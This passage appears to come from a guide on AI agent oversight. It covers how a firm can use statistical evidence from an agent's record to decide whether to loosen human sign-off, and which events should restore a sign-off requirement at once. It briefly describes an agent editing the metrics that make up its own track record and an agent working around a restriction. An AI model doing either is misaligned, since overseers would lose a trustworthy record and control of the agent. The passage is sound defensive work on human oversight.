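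The firm then needs evidence from the agent's record that its harm rate is below that level. After n changes with no harm, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The agent would need about 29 harmless changes in a row to pass the 10% threshold and about 720 to pass the 0.4% one. An agent that rewords buttons could make 29 changes in a few months, but 720 changes at 13 tests a year would take 55 years. Gates on rare and expensive decisions therefore have to stay, however good the agent seems, because the firm will never have enough evidence to remove them.

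The record should count each proposal as the agent submitted it, so one the reviewer had to fix counts as a failure. It should cover one type of change, made by the same model with the same instructions. Someone must also have checked for harm, using data the agent can't edit and waiting long enough for any harm to appear.

Removing a sign-off requirement in stages is safer than removing it all at once. The reviewer could go from checking every change to checking one in five at random, which still gives an estimate of how often changes cause harm. The firm should always require sign-off for changes to metrics and permissions. An agent that can change how the firm measures success can also change its own record, and that record would then no longer be evidence that the agent can be trusted.

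Some events should restore a gate immediately, without waiting for a meeting:

- The agent causes a serious harm, or works around a restriction even harmlessly.
- The firm or its supplier changes the model, the instructions or the tools.
- The agent starts to affect a new group of people, such as customers in another country.
- The monitoring or the switch that reverses changes stops working.
- Harmful changes become more frequent than the record predicted.

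The firm should decide in advance how many harmful changes will bring back a sign-off requirement it has removed. If the record suggested a harm rate of 2%, the firm should expect about one harmful change in the next 50. If the rate were still 2%, four or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger. Any employee should be able to restore the requirement, but only the person who signs off on that kind of decision should be able to remove it again.
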